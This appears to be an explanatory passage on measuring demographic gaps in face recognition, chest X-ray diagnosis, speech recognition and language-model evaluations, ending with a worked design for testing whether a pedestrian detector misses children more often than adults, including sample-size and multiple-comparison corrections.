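British police search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test for the Home Office, used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras. The laboratory searched for these volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six combinations of ethnicity and gender.

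The photographers used the same types of camera for every volunteer and retook shots that were blurred or showed closed eyes. Every image had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Outdoor light, sunglasses and hats varied, and nobody matched the volunteers by hair.

With no threshold, the correct person ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the photographs contained enough detail to identify almost everyone. The gaps appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. A false candidate here is a result returned when the person being searched for is not in the database.

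| | Found, threshold 0.9 | False candidate, threshold 0.8 | False candidate, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Which group appears to do worst depends on the threshold. At 0.9, the software returned no false candidates and missed Black men most often. At 0.8, Black women had by far the most false candidates, and Black men had almost none.

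The laboratory then ran a newer algorithm, from the company Idemia, on the same test photographs, so the volunteers, cameras and hairstyles were unchanged. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors for any group at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on that algorithm's scale. Better software could therefore have removed the gaps in Cognitec's results. The Cognitec version dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the company has updated it several times since.

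A perfect score on 401 people doesn't rule out a gap. The test included 60 Black women, and if none of 60 people has a false match, the true share who would have one could still be as high as 5%. The police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, about a hundred times as many as the test, so each search has many more chances to hit a lookalike. Police might therefore need a stricter threshold, and the gaps return at very strict thresholds. At a threshold of 7,727, the Idemia algorithm found 90.2% of Black women, 95.3% of Black men and 96.0% of white men.

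The mix of people in the database and in the searches also matters. Face recognition software tends to give higher scores to pairs of people of the same gender, so a man who isn't in a mostly male database is more likely than a woman to match someone in it by mistake (Howard, Sirotin and Tipton, 2020). The laboratory's database had equal groups, which suits comparing how the software treats each group but not estimating who comes under suspicion. To estimate that, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the mix of people whom police arrest. At Cognitec's 0.7 threshold, Black women then made up 9% of the false top candidates, down from 37% when all groups were searched equally, though they account for only about 1% of the arrests.

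### Is hair or exposure an excuse?

Balancing for hair is useful to developers because those who see only that women have more errors may spend money collecting more women's faces. Results from the algorithm trained on equal numbers of women and men suggest that this alone would achieve little. Bhatta and colleagues reasonably recommend checking whether test images are equally good for each group before blaming the training data.

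Their result is much less useful to a woman whom the system fails to recognise. The balanced comparison left out about 94% of the images of white women in MORPH, because no beardless man had hair like theirs or the match wasn't close enough. Hair is a mediator here, as body height is for children, so an estimate of how often the system fails women in use has to include its effect.

The balanced figure can come close to performance in actual use when the operator controls the photograph. A passport office can ask everyone to move their hair off their face, although that request mostly affects women. The operator of a camera above a shop entrance can't do this, and nobody can change the hairstyle in a custody photograph that police took years ago. The person in that custody photograph is the one harmed by a false match.

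Exposure is an even weaker excuse, because the operator chooses the camera and the lights. The operator also chooses the software. Cook and colleagues found hardly any effect of skin tone in the most accurate system, so an operator whose system fails darker-skinned people can't attribute the failure to their skin. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

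## What do controls change in medical imaging, speech recognition and language models?

Researchers in medical imaging, speech recognition and language models have to check a test's reference answers as well as its conditions, because the correct answer can be uncertain. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but deciding whether an X-ray shows disease takes an expert, and experts disagree. The correct transcript of a mumbled sentence or translation of an exam question can also be doubtful.

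### Sick patients labelled healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, with 707,626 images in total. Each network scored images for every disease on a list and for "no finding", meaning none of those diseases. Among X-rays with a disease, the underdiagnosis rate was the share that the network called "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide whom to see first, these patients would wait longer.

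In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Only this collection had data on race and insurance. The network was also less likely to flag healthy patients in these groups as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that a network that was just less accurate for these groups would make both kinds of error more often, so they concluded that it was selectively underdiagnosing them.

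A single threshold can produce the same pattern when one group's scores are lower overall. Suppose the disease scores of healthy patients follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of sick patients one centred on 1.7, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.86 finds 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 19% of the healthy. If every score in a second group is 0.3 lower, the same threshold finds 71% of its sick patients and flags 12% of its healthy ones. The network separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, is 0.89 in each. Lowering the second group's threshold by 0.3 would remove the gap without retraining.

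### The objection about the test set

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not separate a biased network from biased data. Groups in these collections differ in age and disease rates, and those differences alone can produce unequal error rates at a shared threshold. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, the Stanford Hospital collection, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women had the label "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15% and 21%. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a similar objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

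Missed diagnoses in the medical records are harder to deal with. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients in an under-served group are sick, but doctors recorded 60 of the sick patients as healthy. A network that copies the doctors perfectly would have a measured error rate of zero, although it misses 10% of the sick. A network that is always right about the disease would seem to be wrong about 60 of the 460 patients recorded as healthy, or 13%. Compared with a group whose records are accurate, the perfect network would appear to have a gap even though the biased one would not.

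Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test images, so any such mistakes were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that nobody could tell whether the networks were fair without better labels or explicit assumptions about how the data arose.

### Equal ages and equal disease

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much of the gap came from the mix of patients. They trained the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and set one threshold for everyone that gave an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then drew new test sets from the original images, with equal numbers of White, Asian and Black patients and the same ages and disease frequencies in each group. The table also gives results for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around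 the lungs.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sick but called "no finding"** | | | |
| CheXpert, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| **Pleural effusions found** | | | |
| CheXpert, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| CheXpert, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |
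| MIMIC-CXR, original test set | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |

Resampling removed the three-point "no finding" gap between Black and White patients in CheXpert and cut the MIMIC-CXR gap from six points to one. The gaps for pleural effusion stayed at five or six points.

The "no finding" result probably changed because the mix of diseases among sick patients differed between groups. Among MIMIC-CXR test images not labeled "no finding", about 38% of White patients' X-rays showed an effusion, compared with about 27% of Black patients'. Effusions seem easier to spot, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that they were less common among underdiagnosed patients than among sick patients overall. Black patients were also about five years younger on average.

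Glocker and colleagues concluded that the networks were worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. Their figures support this for CheXpert, where the AUROC after resampling was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. But in MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Black patients in that dataset also had fewer false alarms (16% against 22%), so the shared threshold explains that gap better than a weaker network.

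Resampling assumes that the labels are right. It also treats age and type of disease as confounders, which is appropriate for testing whether a network handles similar patients alike. But if poorer living conditions make Black patients ill at a younger age, age is partly a mediator. In either case, 25% of the Black patients' X-rays with disease in the Boston test set were classified as healthy, and equalising ages in the analysis does not correct those errors.

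The original gaps barely changed when a network was trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the gaps came from the composition of the test sets. The result could also reflect a labeling fault in both collections, since the same kind of software labeled them.

They also examined the common worry that networks diagnose by recognising a patient's race. A new final layer, trained to predict race from a disease network's internal features, identified White patients in CheXpert with an AUROC of 0.78. The same method reached 0.77 using features from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.70 using features from a network with random weights. Being able to predict race from a network's features is therefore not evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

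### How the X-ray was taken

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with their chest against the detector. When someone is too ill to stand, staff usually take the image from the front at the bedside. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that such technical differences affect networks trained to recognise race. Choosing a separate threshold for each view reduced the underdiagnosis gap without using the patient's race.

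In an invented example, a network wrongly calls 10% of sick patients healthy in bedside images and 30% in standing ones. If 70% of the sick White patients and 50% of the sick Black patients have bedside images, the network misses 16% of the sick White patients and 20% of the sick Black patients. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the network misses 18% of sick patients in both, closes the gap. This assumes that, within each view, sick patients' scores have the same distribution in both groups.

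View is an awkward control because holding it constant also removes some of the differences in how ill patients are. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, notes that view reflects both the imaging technique and the severity of the illness. Medical devices raise a similar problem. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes differences between sets of X-rays in words, found that White and Asian patients differed mostly in devices and procedures, such as implanted ports and breathing tubes. These differences probably reflect hospital practice more than anatomy.

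### Labels that count a right answer as a miss

Software produced most of the labels in these collections by reading radiologists' written reports. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR. One disagreed with the label on 58 images and the other on 49. At least one disagreed on 71 images, and for 61 of these the original report supported the radiologist. The software often mishandled negation, so when a report ruled out a disease, the X-ray could be labelled as having it. The sample was small and deliberately spread across labels, so it does not give the error rate for the whole collection.

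This kind of error inflates underdiagnosis, because a network that correctly calls such an image normal is marked as having missed a disease. It can also create a gap between groups when the software's error rate is the same in each. Suppose 300 of 1,000 White patients and 380 of 1,000 Black patients are healthy, and the software labels all the sick patients correctly but also labels 10% of the healthy in each group as sick. A network that is always right would then have an apparent underdiagnosis rate of 4.1% for White patients (30 of the 730 labelled sick) and 5.8% for Black patients (38 of 658).

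*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) concluded that label errors were a minor cause of bias because radiologists disagreed about equally often across groups, for example on 9.6% of White patients' images. But radiologists could disagree equally often and still share a mistake, such as overlooking a disease more often in one group. The same study reports a race gap of 8.7 points in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision. This area tends to be larger when a disease is more common, even if the network works equally well for every group. An enlarged heart was recorded for 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients, so some of the gap may come from this difference in prevalence.

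### The largest test so far

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine image-processing networks and 13 findings. For each model, they measured the gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest values. They counted false positives for the findings themselves, so a false positive here is a healthy patient flagged as sick, whereas in the "no finding" studies it is a sick patient flagged as healthy.

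| Patients compared | Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | Models with a significant race gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals together | 40 | 117 |
| Boston only | 0 | 107 |
| Stanford only | 0 | 54 |
| Same hospital, view and age band | 0 | 88 |

Hospital confounded the comparison between races, because all the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and about three-quarters of the Asian ones from Stanford. The median gap in false positives was 21 points with both hospitals together, 12 in Boston and 6 at Stanford. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 3 to 4 points within a hospital, because the highest of several noisy figures always exceeds the lowest.

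Despite the zeros, the models may still rank patients better in some groups than in others. In Boston, an AUROC gap typically had to reach 0.082 to be significant, and the median observed gap was 0.060. With view and age band also fixed, the threshold rose to 0.143. The result for false positives is much firmer. It also held when Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained the networks on race-balanced images (a median gap of 9.6 points) and when they used a network with random weights (9.3 points).

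The groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, a typical model found 50% of the diseases in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, and it flagged 13% of the disease-free images for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. This matches the underdiagnosis that the 2021 study reported, but none of the overall race gaps in the share of disease found was significant within a single hospital. Those gaps are harder to confirm than gaps in false positives because images showing a given disease are much rarer than images without it.

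Their method of testing for chance greatly affected the results, because many patients have several X-rays. When they assigned race at random and treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests found a "significant" gap in false positives. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, avoided the problem by keeping one X-ray per patient. They also sampled similar numbers of images of each disease from each race group, and still found a significant gap in "no finding" errors, but not in AUROC. They did not equalise age, so age may account for much of the effect of Glocker and colleagues' resampling.

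Age gaps are harder to attribute to the threshold, because within hospitals 64 of the 117 models had a significant age gap in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* studied a newer kind of model that learns from images and text together. It found that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

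Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine each group's threshold before retraining a model, although they did not test adjusting the thresholds. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued against separate thresholds by race because small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, the hospital has to know each patient's race, and people of mixed or uncertain background don't fit the categories. Lotter's thresholds by view avoid these problems, since the hospital already records the view.

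### Same words, different voices

In speech recognition, the racial gap remained under the best-known control, which matched recordings by the speakers' age and gender. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On the matched recordings, the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

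A speech recogniser of that period had an acoustic part, which linked sounds to possible words, and a language part, which judged which word sequences were likely. Many Black speakers in the interviews used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. If the language part had rarely encountered this grammar in training, it would have favoured the wrong words. The researchers therefore looked for short phrases that both Black and white speakers had used. The gap was just as large on these phrases, so they attributed it to the acoustic part.

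Identical phrases rule out vocabulary, grammar and topic as causes of the gap on those phrases. They do not rule out differences in recording, because the interviews with Black and white speakers came from separate collections, made in different parts of the United States, which may have used different microphones and rooms. But the systems also made more errors on speakers who used more features of the dialect, which points to pronunciation more than to equipment. Black speakers' error rate was 1.8 times that of white speakers, a much wider gap than the one between men and women that disappeared in Liu's test of Qwen2-Audio.

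Pronunciation is a mediator here. A developer who learns that the gap comes from pronunciation knows that more recordings of Black speakers would help more than more text in the dialect. The user gets a bad transcript whatever the cause. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that African American users felt "othered" by such errors.

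More recent tests show that evaluations also need to control for the form of a conversation. *Decoding disparities* compared four systems on recordings of Black and white patients talking with nurses at home. The most accurate, a general-purpose system from Amazon Web Services, had an average word error rate of 59%. The rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven, mainly because the system assigned words to the wrong speaker when people talked quickly or over one another.

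When error rates differ that much by utterance length, a group can have a higher error rate just because its utterances are shorter. If half of one group's utterances were short and half long, its average error rate would be 61.5%. If only 30% of another group's were short, its rate would be 51.7%, a gap of almost ten points even though the system is equally accurate for both groups at each length. Whether to remove that gap depends on why the utterances are short. If nurses interrupt Black patients more, length is a mediator, and equalising it leaves out part of what goes wrong in those conversations.

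### Language models and the wording of the question

With text, as in a simulator, an evaluator can change the group and hold everything else constant. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* used 330 diagnostic puzzles from the journal *Radiology*, each in eight versions, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic categories and two sexes. The findings and the correct diagnosis stayed the same. The study left out diseases that are much more common in one sex, because a doctor should take sex into account for those. The same difficulty arises with race for diseases such as sickle cell disease.

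Gaps between languages are harder to test, because changing the language changes every word. Evaluators usually translate an English exam, and translation errors then distort scores as wrong labels do. Suppose a model would answer 80% of four-option questions correctly in both English and another language, but one in ten translated questions no longer makes sense. The model can only guess on those, so its score in the other language is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 25% = 74.5%, and translation errors alone create a 5.5-point gap.

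Question content can distort comparisons between languages even when the translation is perfect. *Global MMLU* (2024) extended a widely used multiple-choice exam to 42 languages, using professional and community annotators to verify translations. It found that 28% of the original questions required culturally specific knowledge, much of it Western. Models ranked differently on the full exam than on the culturally specific questions alone. A low score in another language may therefore partly measure how little a model knows about the United States when asked in that language, which is a poor guide to how well it serves people who speak it elsewhere.

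Dialect gaps can be tested with fewer confounds because the same question can be written in two dialects. For *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) hired speakers of African American Vernacular English to rewrite more than 1,200 questions from existing tests of mathematics, programming and other reasoning without changing their content or correct answers. Almost all the models they tested did significantly worse on the rewritten versions.

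The rewritten questions might have been harder only because their spelling and phrasing were unusual. The researchers therefore compared them with misspelled questions in standard English, and found that the dialect could lower scores more than the misspellings did. Asking models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering did not close the gap either. As with the identical phrases in speech recognition, the controls strengthened the original finding. They don't rule out the possibility that some rewriting made a question less clear to everyone, which the evaluator could check by having other speakers of the dialect answer it.

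### Confounder, mediator or wrong label

| Control | Role of the factor | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Confounder | Significant race gaps in AUROC disappeared |
| Age and type of disease | Confounder, or partly a mediator if living conditions cause earlier illness | Most of the "no finding" gap disappeared |
| X-ray view | Partly a sign of how ill the patient is | Separate thresholds narrowed the gap |
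| Identical spoken phrases | Mediator (vocabulary and grammar) | None |
| Same question in two dialects | Confounder (question content) | A gap remained |
| Checked translations | Label fault | Depends on the share of bad translations |

As in pedestrian detection, the other controls rely on the labels. Glocker and colleagues used the recorded diagnoses to equalise how common each disease was across groups. If doctors had overlooked disease more often in Black patients, the resampled groups would have had matching rates of recorded disease, but the Black group would still have contained more undiagnosed illness. Radiologists could check for this by rereading a few hundred images from each group without knowing the patients' race.

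## How should a valid subgroup evaluation be designed?

An evaluator who works with existing images can control only for what was recorded. Designing the test before collecting images largely removes that limit. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a detector for a car that will drive in one city misses children more often than adults.

### The gap to estimate

The first step is to define the target quantity precisely enough that two people working separately would calculate the same number. Here it could be the miss rate for people who look under 13, minus the miss rate that people who look over 18 would have in the same mix of light and obstacles. It would cover everyone within 25 metres of the car on the city's streets, at an overlap of 0.5 and the car's own confidence threshold.

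Each part of that definition can change the answer. Setting the limit in metres rather than pixels keeps children in the test at the same distances as adults. The definition specifies the car's threshold because the gap changes with the threshold. It gives adults the same mix of conditions as children because the evaluator cares about the places where children walk. The evaluator also plans to report the raw gap on the city's streets.

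### What to record for each person

The next step is to draw the causal graph. This has to come before filming because the graph shows what to measure, and some measurements, such as distances taken with a laser scanner, are hard to make afterwards.

| Condition | How to record it | Use in the same-scene comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Street and hour | Route log and clock | Adjust, or film both groups on the same streets at the same hours |
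| Distance | Laser scanner | Adjust |
| Light | Brightness of the ground beside the person | Adjust |
| Obstacle in front | Type and height of the object | Adjust |
| Share of the body hidden | Pixel-level outlines | Report only |
| Height in pixels | Labelled box | Report only |
| Clothing | Annotator | Report only, unless the evaluator decides that it isn't part of the group |
| Age label | Every annotator's vote, including "can't tell" | Report how many people have no label, and their miss rate |
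| Identity | One number per person across all frames | Use to calculate the intervals |

The evaluator measures light on the ground because a person's brightness also depends on their skin and clothing. Similarly, the evaluator records the obstacle separately from the share of the body it hides, since the same parked car hides more of a child than of an adult.

### Sorting errors by their cause

Recording the obstacle by hand for thousands of people is slow. Image segmentation, which labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, can do part of the work. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022), Feifel, Franke and colleagues proposed using segmentation to sort detection errors into eight categories. They tried this on the CityPersons validation images, which already had pixel labels.

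| Category | Meaning | Labelled people |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible and at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible but smaller | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Hidden by objects such as cars or signs, or cut off by the image edge | 364 |
| Crowd occlusion | Hidden by other people | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |
| Scale error | False alarm centred on a person, but with a box of the wrong size | |
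| Localisation error | False alarm that partly overlaps a person | |
| Ghost detection | False alarm unrelated to any person | |

The first five categories describe the people a detector can miss, and the other three describe false alarms. The 190-pixel limit is based on stopping distance. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop, and that an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels high at that distance in these images.

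The categories changed which detectors looked good. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. The usual test set leaves out small and heavily hidden people. The design with the worst average score on that set came close to the best one on foreground pedestrians when they counted only ghost detections as false alarms. Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at the lowest confidence threshold.

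Feifel and colleagues didn't compare demographic groups, and their height limit would distort such a comparison. A child 1.2 metres tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 15.5 metres of the car. A clearly visible child 20 metres away, within the braking distance, would therefore count as background, while an adult in the same spot would count as foreground. Using measured distance instead of pixel height solves this, and they expected depth information to improve their categories.

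Subgroup comparisons are usually limited to misses because false alarms are hard to assign to a group. The false-alarm categories could help, because scale and localisation errors lie on or near a labelled person and an evaluator could assign them to that person's group. Ghost detections would still belong to no group.

### Finding both groups in every condition

Suppose the evaluator divides the city's pedestrians into four strata by light and obstacles. (A full evaluation would also divide them by distance.) Random filming would produce very few children at night, so the evaluator keeps filming until each stratum has 800 children and 800 adults. If a stratum stays nearly empty, the evaluator can stage scenes with volunteers, or remove the stratum from the target and say so in the report.

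Within a stratum, it is safer to sample at random from everyone the laser scanner detected than to have annotators pick the people they can see clearly. The scanner also misses some people, but it supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera.

Quotas deliberately distort the mix of conditions, so to calculate the raw gap from a quota sample, the evaluator also needs to know how many children and adults actually appear in each stratum. An unfiltered sample of the same footage can provide these counts.

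### How many people?

The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates that the evaluator expects. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the gap if it exists. For miss rates of 8% and 10%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.0900) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 people per group

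Halving the gap from two points to one roughly quadruples the required sample size. Wilson and colleagues reported larger sample sizes for a five-point gap in AP because they used a much more conservative bound.

Children are rarer than adults on most streets, but an evaluator can use a smaller sample of children by including more adults. With five times as many adults as children, about 2,050 children and 10,300 adults are enough. However many adults are included, the evaluation still needs at least about 1,770 children, three times as many as Li and colleagues had.

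The 3,200 people per group are enough to detect one gap across all four strata. To detect a two-point gap separately in each stratum, the evaluator needs 3,200 people per group in every stratum, or 12,800 per group in total. Dividing the 5% significance level by four to allow for chance findings across the four tests (the Bonferroni correction) raises that total to about 18,200 per group. Harder conditions require more people, because miss rates near 50% vary most by chance. To distinguish a 40% miss rate from a 42% one behind obstacles at night, the evaluator needs about 9,500 people per group in that stratum, even without the correction.

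An uneven sample also makes estimates less precise. If 90% of the people in each group are in daytime images and the target gives day and night equal weight, 3,200 people give only about as much precision as 1,150 split evenly between day and night, assuming similar miss rates in both. Half the result then depends on the 320 people in night-time images.

### Ten frames are not ten people

Repeated frames of one pedestrian are not independent, so a test needs more of them. The design effect is the factor by which the number rises:

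design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the correlation between results for two frames of the same person. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for different people, and 1 if they are always the same. With ten frames per person and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. A test with 3,200 frames of 320 children is then as precise as a test with one frame each of about 580 children. If the adults' frames are equally correlated, the margin of error on the gap grows from 1.4 points to 3.3, which is wider than the gap the evaluator hoped to detect.

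Longer videos help very little because, at that correlation, any number of frames of one child gives no more information than two independent observations. The evaluator therefore needs at least 1,600 different children. The evaluator can estimate ρ with a small pilot test.

The simplest solution is to give each person one result, for instance by counting someone as missed if the detector misses them in at least half of the frames as the car approaches. This changes what is being measured, arguably for the better, because a single missed frame may not matter if the detector finds the person in the next one. It also stops people who stay in view longer from counting more.

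### Fixing the analysis first

Before seeing any results by group, the evaluator writes down the strata, weights, exclusions, confidence threshold, main comparison and method for calculating confidence intervals. Otherwise the evaluator could try five thresholds and three minimum group sizes and report whichever combination looks most striking. If those 15 analyses were independent and there were no gap, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 54%. The real analyses would overlap because they use the same people, so the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

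Shuffled labels make it easier to write the analysis code in advance. The evaluator randomly assigns "child" and "adult" labels within each stratum, runs the whole analysis, and repeats this many times. The adjusted gaps should centre on zero, and about 5% of them should be significant. If far more are significant, the code or the intervals are wrong, and the evaluator can fix them without having seen the real gap.

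The plan should also set the largest gap that counts as negligible, because a non-significant result is not evidence of equal performance. If the limit is two points, the evaluator can call the gap negligible only when the whole 95% interval for the gap lies between −2 and +2 points. If both groups' true miss rate is 9%, the evaluator needs about 4,300 people per group for an 80% chance of getting such an interval, which is more than detecting a two-point gap requires.

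Barocas and colleagues think a confirmatory evaluation is most feasible when there are a few especially important groups and few other factors affect performance. They also note that outsiders' tests may be more credible, while the development team understands the system better. To combine these strengths, the team could help draw the graph, and an outside evaluator could keep the test images and run the analysis.

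### Reporting both gaps

These are invented results for the city, with 800 children and 800 adults in each stratum. The percentages in the second and third columns come from the separate count of people on the street.

| | Children on the street | Adults on the street | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, in the open | 50% | 60% | 5% | 4% | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) |
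| Day, behind an obstacle | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% | 4.0 (0.2 to 7.8) |
| Night, in the open | 5% | 25% | 12% | 10% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.1) |
| Night, behind an obstacle | 5% | 5% | 45% | 40% | 5.0 (0.2 to 9.8) |
| **Raw gap, each group's own mix** | | | 13.4% | 8.5% | 4.9 (3.2 to 6.5) |
| **Adjusted gap, children's mix** | | | 13.4% | 10.9% | 2.5 (0.6 to 4.3) |

About half of the raw gap would remain if adults walked where children do. Pooling the quota sample as collected would give a gap of 3.0 points, but that figure would not apply to any real street, because no street has a quarter of its pedestrians standing behind obstacles at night.

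The intervals for the two overall gaps treat the street count as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The report should also include the causal graph, because Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating causal assumptions alongside results by subgroup. A reader who disagrees with an arrow in the graph can then see which number it affects.

### When there are many subgroups

Evaluators often want results for every combination of age, gender and skin tone, and then quote the gap between the best and worst groups. That gap is biased upward. Suppose a detector misses exactly 10% of people in every group, and the evaluator splits 4,000 people into five equal groups. By chance alone, the highest and lowest measured miss rates will differ by about 2.5 percentage points on average. With 20 equal groups, the average difference will be about 8 points.

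Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, were all too high. To an evaluator comparing attributes, a system may therefore seem more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages.

They propose a correction for one of the summaries, the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups' results, so the evaluator subtracts that average squared error. In the example with 20 groups of 200 people, each miss rate has a standard error of 2.1 points, or 4.5 when squared. If the measured miss rates had a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9), the corrected variance would be 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

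Confidence intervals need a second correction. Evaluators often calculate them by bootstrapping, which resamples the people in the test set. Resampling adds chance variation to what is already in the data, so the evaluator has to subtract roughly twice as much. In simulations of 100 groups, 95% intervals with the double correction contained the true variance in 93% to 99.7% of runs. Uncorrected intervals contained it in at most 15% of runs, and in none when the groups were truly equal.

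Lum and colleagues then tested a model that predicts income from census data. Without correction, its rate of correctly identifying high earners seemed to differ significantly between races and between age groups. With the double correction, the intervals included zero.

An evaluator can avoid overstating the largest gap by using half of the data to find the worst-scoring group and the other half to measure its gap. Chance variation in the second half didn't affect which group was chosen, so the second measurement isn't inflated.

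Small groups have the further problem that their own data say little about them. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the example of a hospital test set of 5,000 patients that included only six Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators usually drop such groups or merge them into "other". Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate every group's score together, as a baseline plus an effect for each attribute, an effect for the exact combination, and effects for other features such as earlier hospital visits. They choose the effects that minimise:

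Σ (estimate − measured score)² / variance of the measured score + λ × Σ |effect|

The first sum runs over the groups, and dividing by the variance gives more weight to large groups. The second part penalises effects, so the method keeps only those the data support. If λ is zero, each group gets its own measured score, and if λ is very large, all groups get the same estimate. The evaluator chooses a value in between by checking which one best predicts held-out data.

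For a pedestrian detector, the estimate for older dark-skinned women would draw on results for other older people, other women and other dark-skinned people. In the hospital data, where each estimate could be checked against results from about 74,000 admissions, the method was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Another method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

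However, the method pulls estimates for unusual groups towards those of the others. If the detector really does fail on one small combination of attributes, the estimate will understate the problem, so the report should also show the group's measured score. Herlihy and colleagues detected no differences between groups in the share of high-risk patients whom the hospital model missed. They concluded that the sample was too small to tell whether the model served all groups equally.

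### What rules and standards ask

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training and test data for possible biases and to make the data sufficiently representative. It does not prescribe a method for comparing groups, so developers decide whether and how to adjust for confounds. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so these provisions don't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. For biometric systems such as face recognition, the standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups.

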